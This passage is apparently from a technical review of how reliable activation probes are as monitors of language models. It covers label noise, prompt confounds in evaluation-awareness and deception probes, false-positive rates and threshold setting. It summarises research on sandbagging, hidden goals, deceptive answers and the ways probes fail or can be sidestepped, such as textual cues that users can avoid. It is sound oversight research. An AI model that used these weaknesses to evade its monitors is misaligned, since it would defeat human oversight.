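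*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared the mean difference with the weights of a trained probe as directions for telling reasoning from memorisation. Both had an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher across the model's 28 layers, but their average cosine was 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. The paper reasonably takes this similarity as evidence of a real low-dimensional structure, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would have a cosine near zero. But if there is one true direction, at least one of the two estimates must be 16 degrees or more away from it.

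*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports that arbitrary directions had a mean AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, which is above the chance level of 0.5. Random directions are therefore a better baseline for a weak probe than 0.5.

### Many examples of one class and few of the other

Harmless examples are usually easy to collect and harmful ones scarce. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the squared length of the error is

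dσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

Adding negative examples shrinks only the second term. If the classes start out balanced, even unlimited negatives would help no more than doubling both classes.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the second term. A concept activation vector is the direction that a linear classifier finds between examples of a concept and randomly chosen examples. They held the concept examples fixed, drew N random ones, and proved that the variance of the resulting vector falls roughly as 1/N, both for logistic regression and for the mean difference. To test this, they varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors at each value and repeated the procedure ten times. The variance followed the predicted pattern for images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. The mean difference gave the most stable vectors for a given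 amount of computation, so they recommend that practitioners use it with as many random examples as their available compute allows.

However, a stable direction can still be wrong. As N grows, the vector settles on a direction that still contains the sampling error of the fixed concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau mention that a concept in one widely used image collection has 50 examples on average. In the running example, 50 positives and unlimited negatives would give a cosine of 0.55, the same as 100 of each, and repeated runs with new negatives would all produce the same direction.

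Increasing N doesn't always stabilize quantities computed from the vector. One popular score is the share of inputs for which moving along the concept direction makes a given prediction more likely. Its variance often stopped falling as N grew, because the effect on some inputs was close to zero and kept changing sign. Averaging the score over several independent runs reduced the variance.

Positive examples are usually scarce in safety work, where a developer might have thousands of harmless transcripts and a handful that show real misconduct. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) simulated this situation by training probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. They trained several kinds of probe with either equal numbers of positives and negatives or a large fixed set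 of negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty), and averaged the results of the five best.

With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. The angle formula produces a similar pattern in the running example, where going from balanced classes to 1,750 negatives adds 0.04 to the AUROC with one positive, 0.08 with ten and 0.007 with a hundred. The match is only suggestive, because the spam and honesty probes were not mean differences.

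The benefit didn't fully carry over to other data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives, but the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC fell by 0.011 and the detection rate by 5.9 points. One possible reason is that thousands of emails show very precisely what ordinary email looks like, but ordinary text messages look different.

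They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when they started from very few real examples. They suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, and they found some of that text highly similar when they read it. They also acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for these models, so a handful of positives may not be enough for subtler misconduct.

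### Wrong labels that shorten the difference, and wrong labels that turn it

Suppose that a share p of the texts labelled deceptive are really honest, and a share q of those labelled honest are really deceptive. If the mislabelled texts are otherwise typical of their true class, the average of the "deceptive" group is (1 − p)μ₁ + pμ₀ and that of the "honest" group is (1 − q)μ₀ + qμ₁. Subtracting gives

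(1 − p − q)Δ.

Wrong labels shorten the mean difference but don't change its direction, even if the labeller makes one kind of mistake far more often than the other. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that wrong labels also change only the length of the discriminant vector when both classes have the same error rate.

The sampling error doesn't shrink along with the difference, so the estimated direction ends up further from the true one. If p and q are both 20%, the difference keeps 60% of its length. In the running example with 1,000 examples per class, the cosine then falls from 0.90 to 0.78, and getting back to 0.90 takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many examples. If p and q are both 40%, it takes 25 times as many.

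Things are different when the mislabelled texts have something in common. Take equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, and a judge who labels every deceptive answer correctly but also marks the most evasive fifth of the honest ones as deceptive. Let v be the average displacement of those evasive answers from the centre of the honest class. They make up a sixth of the "deceptive" group, which moves its average by v/6, and their absence moves the average of the "honest" group by −v/4. The mean difference becomes

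(5/6)Δ + (5/12)v.

If evasiveness is unrelated to deception, v is perpendicular to Δ, and the direction turns by an angle whose tangent is |v|/(2|Δ|). In the running example, the most evasive fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, so the direction turns by only 7 degrees. Sampling error would turn it further than that until the training set had well over 10,000 examples per class.

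In real activations, though, some features vary much more than others. If the standard deviation along evasiveness were 5 instead of 1, the direction would turn by 30 degrees, and more data from the same judge would not correct this. A test set labeled by the same judge would not reveal the problem either, because the tilted direction predicts that judge's labels better than the true direction does.

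Some content-dependent errors leave the direction unchanged. Labellers often get borderline cases wrong. If those cases differ from the rest of their class only in lying closer to the other class, v is parallel to Δ, and the errors affect only the length of the estimated direction.

### When a flexible probe fits the wrong labels

The mean difference weights every example in a class equally, so random label errors largely average out. Logistic regression gives the most weight to examples that the current fit gets wrong. A mislabelled example deep inside the opposite class adds a large loss, and training tilts the probe to reduce it.

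A probe can usually fit every wrong label when the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples. To do so, it has to use whatever is peculiar to each mislabelled text, which is mostly noise.

Wrong labels can ruin a direction even in two dimensions. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio about linear classifiers without an offset. It shows that on some perfectly separable datasets, any rate of random label flips makes logistic regression and similar methods no better than guessing, even with unlimited data. Van Rooyen and colleagues tried one such dataset with 800 training examples. With 40% of labels flipped, a support vector machine (a close relative of logistic regression) got 42% of the test cases wrong on average, while a classifier that uses only class averages, like the mean difference, made no errors. That dataset is a worst case.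 On one ordinary dataset with clean labels, the classifier based on averages did much worse than the support vector machine, with 19% errors against 5%.

A penalty on the length of w moves a probe between these extremes. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the direction found by logistic regression approaches the one based on class averages, and so becomes as robust to random label flips. With clean labels, a very strong penalty removes the advantage of accounting for the spread.

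Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured how much wrong labels reduce the accuracy of a standard logistic probe, using image features rather than language-model activations. They trained probes on three unmodified pretrained image networks, using 5,000 photographs, to recognise ten kinds of object. They replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested on correctly labelled photographs. For the network EfficientNet-B0, the probe's accuracy fell from 88.8% with clean labels to 49.0% with 40% wrong ones.

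They then limited the probe to the directions in which the features varied most. Keeping about 60 of the 1,280 directions raised accuracy at 40% wrong labels to 85.0%. For the other two networks, the same restriction raised accuracy from 64.0% to 76.7% and from 60.4% to 73.2%. The first 40 directions contained at least 98.5% of the differences between the class averages, so the probe had been using the rest mainly to fit wrong labels. Restricting the probe to randomly chosen directions also helped, but less.

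Wang and Zhang present limiting the dimensions as a way to diagnose where a probe overfits, and don't recommend it as a remedy. In all six noisy settings, a probe that kept all the dimensions, with its penalty tuned on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, scored 0.6 to 2.7 points higher than a probe with both the penalty and the number of dimensions tuned. On a harder task with 100 kinds of object, limiting the dimensions gave no benefit at 20% wrong labels and only 1.7 points at 40%.

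For language models, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested a different remedy for random label errors, which was to train probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels on up to 40 datasets, and adding these probes to the ordinary ones brought no meaningful improvement at any error rate.

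## Does the probe measure the concept, or the prompts and text used to train it?

A probe can learn the wrong direction even with unlimited training examples, as in the case of the judge who marked evasive answers as deceptive. This can also happen when every label is correct, for example if the deceptive training texts tend to be more formal than the honest ones.

For the mean difference, we can write this systematic error down. Suppose a second feature, such as a multiple-choice layout, shifts activations by a vector v. A share a of the examples with the concept have the feature, and so do a share b of those without it. If the shifts from the concept and the feature simply add up, the mean difference approaches

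Δ + (a − b)v.

This expression doesn't depend on the number of examples. If a = 0.9, b = 0.1, and v is perpendicular to Δ and the same length, the direction is 39 degrees off. The error disappears only if the feature is equally common in both classes.

### A test detector that responded to layout

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers care about it because a model that behaves better when tested would make their tests misleading. They often look for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from real user requests. Most benchmark questions have a rigid layout and most user requests don't, so a − b is close to 1.

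Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, using 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 user requests of similar length. Another language model then rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of layout and purpose, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

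The second probe may not detect evaluation either. Both of its sets of ordinary requests came from the same collection of conversations, so it could have learned to recognise that collection. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 test prompts from two safety benchmarks, and both probes classified all of them as ordinary use.

### Dividing the variance among the choices behind a score

The reliability λ lumps all error together, but to improve a measurement, a researcher needs to know which choices the error comes from. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, divides a score's variance among those choices. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains the method for recordings of brain and body signals. The researcher first names the objects to be compared, such as people, and the facets, which are the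 measurement conditions that could have been different, such as trials, sessions or tasks. A facet is random if the conditions used are a sample from a larger set that the conclusions should cover, and fixed if the conclusions concern only those conditions. One analysis then estimates how much variance comes from each facet and each combination of facets, and a second uses these estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

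For evaluation-awareness probes, the objects are language models, and the facets include the prompts that define the direction and the items on which it is scored. Suppose that models A and B score 0.70 and 0.65 with one prompt. If another prompt lowers both scores by 0.10, A still ranks first. If it gives 0.60 and 0.75 instead, the ranking reverses. Only this second kind of change, an interaction between model and prompt, counts as error when the aim is to rank the models. The generalizability coefficient is

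G = V_m / (V_m + V_mp/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn)),

where V_m is the variance between models, V_mp the variance of the model-by-prompt interaction, V_mi that of the model-by-item interaction, V_r the remainder, k the number of prompts and n the number of item sets. A stricter coefficient, for judging a model's absolute level, also counts prompt effects that all models share.

Repeating a measurement reveals only the error from whatever changes between repeats. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model scored the same 20 responses twice with the same instructions. The scores didn't change, so the reliability was 1.000, but a poor judge that was equally consistent would get the same figure. Some choices, such as the scoring method, are fixed for a whole study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,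 Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over items, prompts and repeated runs doesn't reduce the effect of the scoring method, and that researchers have to average across different designs instead.

### One concept, 36 pairs of prompts

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël applied this theory to evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six texts telling a model that it is being evaluated and six telling it that it is in ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairings. The task text was byte-identical within each pairing. For each model and pairing, Noël computed the mean difference and scored it by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 on 400 separate items, using the layer where that distance was largest.

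Two directions built from the same pairing on separate halves of the task items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairings had an average cosine of 0.375, which is an angle of 68 degrees. The split-half check from the previous section measures only sampling error, so each of these directions would have scored as almost perfect. Noël found that 27.3% of the variance in direction was common to all pairings. We estimate from this that a typical pairing's direction was about 58 degrees from the average direction over all 36.

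The scores also depended on the prompts. For the four Qwen2.5 models in the main analysis, which range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The generalizability coefficient for one pairing and one set of items was 0.018. More pairings, with the number of items held at the study's value, could raise it to 0.541. More items could raise it to at most 0.021, because they don't reduce V_mp. By the formula above, this limit means that V_mp is about 47 times V_m, since 1/(1 + 47) is 0.021.

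The choice of texts to contrast can change whether larger models appear more evaluation-aware, a question on which two earlier studies had reported opposite trends. When Noël contrasted a notice about human oversight with a text telling the model that it was an agent midway through a live job, the score's correlation with the logarithm of model size was +0.94. When the second text was instead about a private everyday chat, the correlation was −0.82. Of the 36 pairings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

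A correlation across four models can easily take either sign by chance, and Noël calculates that random slopes would have produced much of this pattern. But when Noël split the scoring items in half, the pairings' slopes in the two halves correlated at 0.78, so the choice of items explains little of the differences in slope. It remains uncertain how these pairings would behave on other models.

The coefficient is imprecise for the same reason. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated one for safety scores under different software set-ups, using five models, and got 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families, with six and four models. Positive and negative correlations both appeared again, and the model's share of the variance was again small, but the coefficients across the three families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. The finding that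 prompts matter more than items is much better supported than any particular value of the coefficient.

Noël also designed the 36 pairings deliberately, so they may vary more than the prompts researchers would normally write. Noël defends the design by noting that both published correlations fall within its range. That shows the range isn't absurdly wide, but two studies can't show how common the extreme pairings are in practice. If true differences between models are as large as the published scores suggest, about nine pairings would raise the coefficient to the conventional 0.80.

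Matching the prompts more carefully doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that this makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. The matching does rule out differences in topic. But Noël's task texts matched exactly, and the directions still depended on how the prompts announced the evaluation.

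The items used for scoring can also be at fault. A classifier that saw only which words each of the 400 items contained separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then rebuilt one published set of directions using randomly scrambled labels, which carried no information about evaluation. The rebuilt directions' scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones.

### Told to deceive, or lying?

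Deception probes have a similar ambiguity in their labels. A common way to train them is to give a model the same task under an honest and a deceptive instruction and label each activation by the instruction. The label then means "told to deceive", while the monitor is supposed to detect "lied". Jayabahu worked out how often the two agree. Take cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, with the two instructions equally common. If the model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and at rate d under the deceptive one, the labels agree on a share

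½[(1 − h) + d]

of the cases. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both instructions, so the share was 1 and no amount of training data could have shown which label the probe had learned. Llama-3.1-8B lied at rates of 0.118 and 0.688, which gives 0.785. The remaining 21.5% of cases could in principle separate the two labels.

Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't state the bit, so that no response was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new episodes and new wordings. A high AUROC for this label is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies. Testing whether such probes detect lying was harder, because the models seldom disobeyed. Only two of five held-out wordings had at least 25 obedient and 25 disobedient cases, and the AUROCs for distinguishing obedient from disobedient cases were 0.607 and 0.080.

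The probe from the first section that ranked rival trials almost perfectly backwards is an extreme case of the same problem. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite on rival trials, so its AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. But the labels don't determine which of the two a probe detects. Two other models always gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally trials detected the truth on rival trials with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

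Retraining a probe for every condition can exaggerate the differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on each wording had AUROCs for the truth from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had almost inverted the model's representation. A single probe trained on a reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so most of the spread came from the retraining. But a fixed probe isn't always better. When the model had to work out the bit from a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, one fixed probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

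Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the choice of instructions affects deception probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and each of the other choices explained less than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. On one dataset of lies, training with a generic pair about honest and deceptive people gave an AUROC of 0.374, while training with a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. However, the researchers identified the better pair only after seeing the results.

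The researchers conclude that the instructions capture a model's intent to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. During training, the model's response was the same factual statement under both instructions, and the researchers left out its last five tokens to keep the probe from relying on whether the statement was true. This works, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects an intention or only the lingering effect of the instruction's words.

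### Text that gives the behaviour away

A probe can also perform well because the text itself reveals the behaviour. A test transcript may contain the system prompt that ordered the misconduct, or reasoning in which the model announces it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, and found that filtering out the revealing tokens lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

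The researchers then trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. For bias, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89. This comparison is harder to interpret than the filtering one because it changes the model as well as the text. A model trained to give wrong answers may do so out of habit, with no internal sign of underperforming for a probe to find.

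*Telling FIBS* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence that probes can generalise beyond the kind of text used to train them. Its probes, trained only on contextual falsehoods, also detected falsehoods that models told about themselves, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers also tested the probes on eight models that they had trained to have hidden goals. The probes had to distinguish false denials of a model's own goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have, with the model's written reasoning removed. Their median AUROC was 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 for a score based on the model's self-report. The researchers argue that in one case the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal. Once its context included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe classified its denials with an AUROC of 0.93.

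So probes don't always need text that names the behaviour. The two studies used different models, behaviours and training data, and their results don't show which difference made the second set of probes work.

### Equally accurate probes can depend on different things

High accuracy doesn't rule out a second feature even when the labels are unambiguous. *Decodability Is Not Validity*, by Ayal Klein, gives a short proof. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, let N be the same for an unwanted feature, and compare the scores

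T and T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

The second score is at least 1 for every positive example and at most α for every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. Only the second score changes when someone edits N but not T.

Klein measured this sensitivity in four settings, including the restaurant reviews from the second section. Klein arranged the training sets so that the unwanted feature matched the concept in 90% of examples, so a − b = 0.8. In one setting, the probes distinguished surgeons from nurses in biographies, and the unwanted feature was gender. On Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. Changing only the names, pronouns and other gendered words moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the distance between the scores for the two occupations.

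The correlation in the training data caused most of this. In ordinary product reviews, whether writers refer to themselves is unrelated to whether they liked the product. For equally accurate Qwen probes trained on reviews where the two were correlated, editing the first-person words moved the sentiment score by 11% to 22% of the distance between the classes. Training on uncorrelated examples removed most of the net shift for gender and first-person wording, but some remained for food and service. The food and service directions were far from perpendicular, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so the score for one also changes with the other.

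Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the unwanted feature ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. A better method was to choose the probe that did best on development examples where the concept and the feature disagreed. In the surgeon and nurse setting on Qwen, this lowered the average sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 of the distance between the classes and reduced AUROC by 0.001. Removing the feature's direction before training lowered the sensitivity to 0.03. Both methods require labels for the unwanted feature, so someone has to identify it first. Klein also relied on two language models to check that the edits changed nothing else, and agreement between the two models was only poor to moderate.

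In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) make the stronger claim that a probe can reach nearly the usual accuracy without being trained on any examples of the concept. They trained probes on the activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 148 kinds of object, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. For each object, they then trained a second probe whose positive examples were 50 new images that lacked the object but that the first probe had wrongly flagged. The second probes had an average accuracy of 74% on the original task, compared with 81% for the first. The mean cosine similarity between the directions of each object's two probes was 0.62.

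Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute much of the first probes' accuracy to spurious correlations, such as roads in pictures of cars. The experiment supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the false positives were selected for scoring highest along the first direction. A probe trained on them would partly recover that direction even if that direction represented the object perfectly. The pictures that the researchers generated to match each direction as closely as possible are better evidence. For the car probe, these showed vegetation and stretches of road.

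### When a textual cue is good enough

A probe can still be a useful detector if it responds to words that reliably accompany a behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules, are necessarily present in the text. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, an online essay, calls probes highly reasonable for detecting them, but argues that evaluating probes for internal deception, which nobody can judge from the output alone, will require better methods. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of data, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of their ten deception datasets. Some of those probes may well rely on cues peculiar to one dataset, but that would do no harm in traffic with the same cues.

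However, the cue has to remain tied to the behaviour. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that used numerical representations of the text instead of activations. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed texts from different models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, which doesn't help an operator who monitors only one model. Users can also learn to avoid the words that trigger a monitor.

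When researchers use a probe to study relationships, a cue can bias the results even if it persists, because the probe's errors can still be differential, as with the curt answers in the second section.

### Processing choices and rounding

Software details can also shift a probe's score. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published procedure that all fit its description but differed in details such as whether to drop blank tokens before averaging. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other component. A different line-ending convention in the prompt file once reversed the sign of a main result in the project.

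Rounding matters far less, because it leaves the prompt unchanged. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size or number format never moved a probe's accuracy on prompts by more than 0.47 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. In the less precise bfloat16 format, the same change flipped 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the prompt but changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. By the twentieth token, the two runs had produced different tokens for 25% of texts.

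Accuracy doesn't capture all of the resulting changes in verdicts. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of verdicts differed between runs, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 points because new errors and new correct verdicts nearly cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example. Khatri also expects safety probes to be more sensitive to differences between runs than these sentiment and spam probes, because safety probes run at low false-positive rates on harder cases that lie closer to the threshold.

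## How do a probe's errors change what a monitor reports?

If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a monitor that catches 90% of deceptive answers and flags only 1% of honest ones will be wrong more than 99% of the times it raises a flag. To interpret a flag, an operator needs to know not only these error rates but also how common the behaviour is, how many chances the monitor gets to raise a flag, and whether live traffic resembles the examples used to set the threshold.

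### When the behaviour is rare

In a million answers, 100 would be deceptive, and the monitor would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 honest answers, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, would be right. If π is the share of answers that are deceptive, the share of flags that are right is

PPV = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)).

| Share of answers that are deceptive | PPV at a 1% false-positive rate | PPV at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
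|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The true-positive rate is 90% in every row. Raising it to 100% would increase the PPV in the last row only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would increase it to 8.3%. Operators rarely know π precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting PPV for a range of plausible π values. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks may make up a larger share of cases.

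A PPV measured on one set of data can be badly wrong for another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) showed this with financial data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They took a rule that detects economic announcements from jumps in a stock-index future, ran it on three sets of dates, and checked its flags against official records. On the US Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had announcements, the PPV was 100%. On first Fridays, 82% of which had announcements, it was 91%. On a third set, where 10.5% of dates had announcements, it was 18.3%. Averaging the first two PPVs would have predicted 95.5% for the third set, while the formula above gave 17.7%. The Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed the rule's 36% false-positive rate, because they all had announcements.

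Probe developers often test on data with many positives. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), half the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, meaning they could lead to serious harm. The best probe caught 43% of these at a 1% false-positive rate. Its PPV was therefore 98% on the test sets, but it would be 4% in traffic where one conversation in 1,000 was high-stakes.

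### How errors build up over many steps

Monitors often score every token of an answer or every step of a task, and a single flag may be enough to stop the whole task. If each harmless step has a probability p of a false flag and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a probe has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 500-step task is 39%. To keep that chance at 1%, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.002%.

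Steps in the same task usually share a topic and a writing style, so their errors are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits, for any kind of dependence, on the chance that a task has at least one false flag. The chance is lowest, at p, when a task with a false flag at one step has one at every step. It is highest, at np (or 1, if np is larger), when no task has more than one false flag. In the example, the limits are 0.1% and 50%. If the scores are normally distributed and all 500 steps share half of their variance, the chance is about 11%. The average number of false flags per task is still 0.5, but they occur in fewer tasks than they would if the errors were independent.

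*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured the effect of this clustering. In each episode, one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, and a probe scored every call to the second agent's model before the model wrote anything. Harmless episodes, in which the second agent never gave in, had a median of 23 scored calls. At a false-positive rate of 5% per call, independent errors would have produced at least one false flag in 69% of these episodes. Clustering reduced this to 59%, about what 17 independent calls would produce.

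Long inputs cause the same problem when a probe's final score is the highest score at any token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on harmless coding requests, both in short form and padded with public code to over 900,000 tokens on average. Padding raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 13.6% for a linear probe that took the highest moving average over tokens, and from 1.1% to 82% for one of the more elaborate probes that took maxima.

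Averaging over all tokens avoids the build-up, but it also dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. A linear probe that averaged this way flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99% of the long attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3% of the long attacks.

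### The threshold is an estimate

To set a threshold, an operator scores a sample of harmless examples and picks a value that few of them exceed. A different sample would give a different threshold. Suppose the operator has m independent examples and sets the threshold at the highest score. The true false-positive rate is above α only if all m examples score below the level that a fraction α of harmless traffic exceeds, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. With 1,000 examples, the operator might expect a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, but there is a 37% chance that the true rate is higher and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%.

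To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than α, the operator needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

harmless examples. That is 59 examples for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These are bare minimums, because they require a threshold that no harmless example exceeds, and such a threshold may miss many real cases. Estimating the rate to within about a fifth of its value takes around 100 false positives, which means 10,000 harmless examples at a rate of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

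The examples must also be independent. If the operator cares about false flags per task, 500 steps from one task are much closer to one example than to 500. In one of Gao's four experiments, which used a web-browsing agent, the data for setting the threshold had only 23 independent harmless task templates. Even a 10% false-flag rate requires 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

Setting the threshold on the probe's training examples is worse than setting it on a few new ones, because training pushes the two classes' scores apart. In the running example with 100 training examples per class, the honest training answers score on average 3.8 standard deviations lower than new honest answers. A threshold that only 1% of the honest training answers exceed would flag about 93% of new honest answers. Real activations vary in fewer dimensions than the example's, so the effect should be smaller,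 but it doesn't disappear. Raghav set a threshold on training episodes to flag about 5% of harmless episodes, but it flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes.

Even a well-estimated threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate if harmless traffic changes. If the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve and all rise by half a standard deviation, a 1% false-positive rate becomes 3.4% and a 0.1% rate becomes 0.5%, a larger relative increase.

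Gao found a mismatch of this kind in a test where an AI agent read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a false alarm was a flag on any of its safe attempts. Thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. If the new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones, the main probe would have had only a 0.2% chance of a rate that high.

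### Ranking is not calibration

Adding 5 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, although every answer might now exceed the threshold.

The probabilities that a probe assigns can also be wrong while the ranking is perfect. We saw this with probes trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, whose probabilities are far too high where deception is rare. If the probabilities are right for balanced data and only the share π changes in live traffic, the correct odds are

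odds in traffic = odds from the probe × π/(1 − π).

A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the odds become 99 to 9,999, so the true probability is about 1%.

McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, so they chose which uncertain conversations to pass to a larger model by taking those ranked closest to the median rather than those scoring near 50%. This works for a batch of conversations, but a monitor that must judge each one as it arrives needs a fixed threshold.

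Like the *AgentDecept* probe, one of Gao's probes ranked attempts well but did much worse at a strict threshold. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false positives it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. For a probe that predicts refusals, Gao also tried training specifically for false-positive rates below 10%. This lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but the probe caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false positives. Gao treats this result as exploratory, and a version trained for a 5% rate did worse than the original.

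### When only some inputs carry the concept

Hai and Li studied what happens when many inputs contain no sign of the concept. In their model, only a share α of the inputs in each class contains such a sign. The rest are neutral, and their activations are centred midway between the two classes whatever their label.

The AUROC follows from comparing a random positive input with a random negative one. With probability α² both carry a sign, and the positive scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2), as before. With probability 2α(1 − α) only one does, so the centres are s/2 apart instead of s. With probability (1 − α)² neither does, and the ranking is a coin toss. The best possible AUROC is therefore

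α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

For s = 6 and α = 0.3, this is 0.090 + 0.413 + 0.245, or about 0.75. Perfect separation would raise it only to 0.755. Under these assumptions, the limit holds for every classifier, including nonlinear ones.

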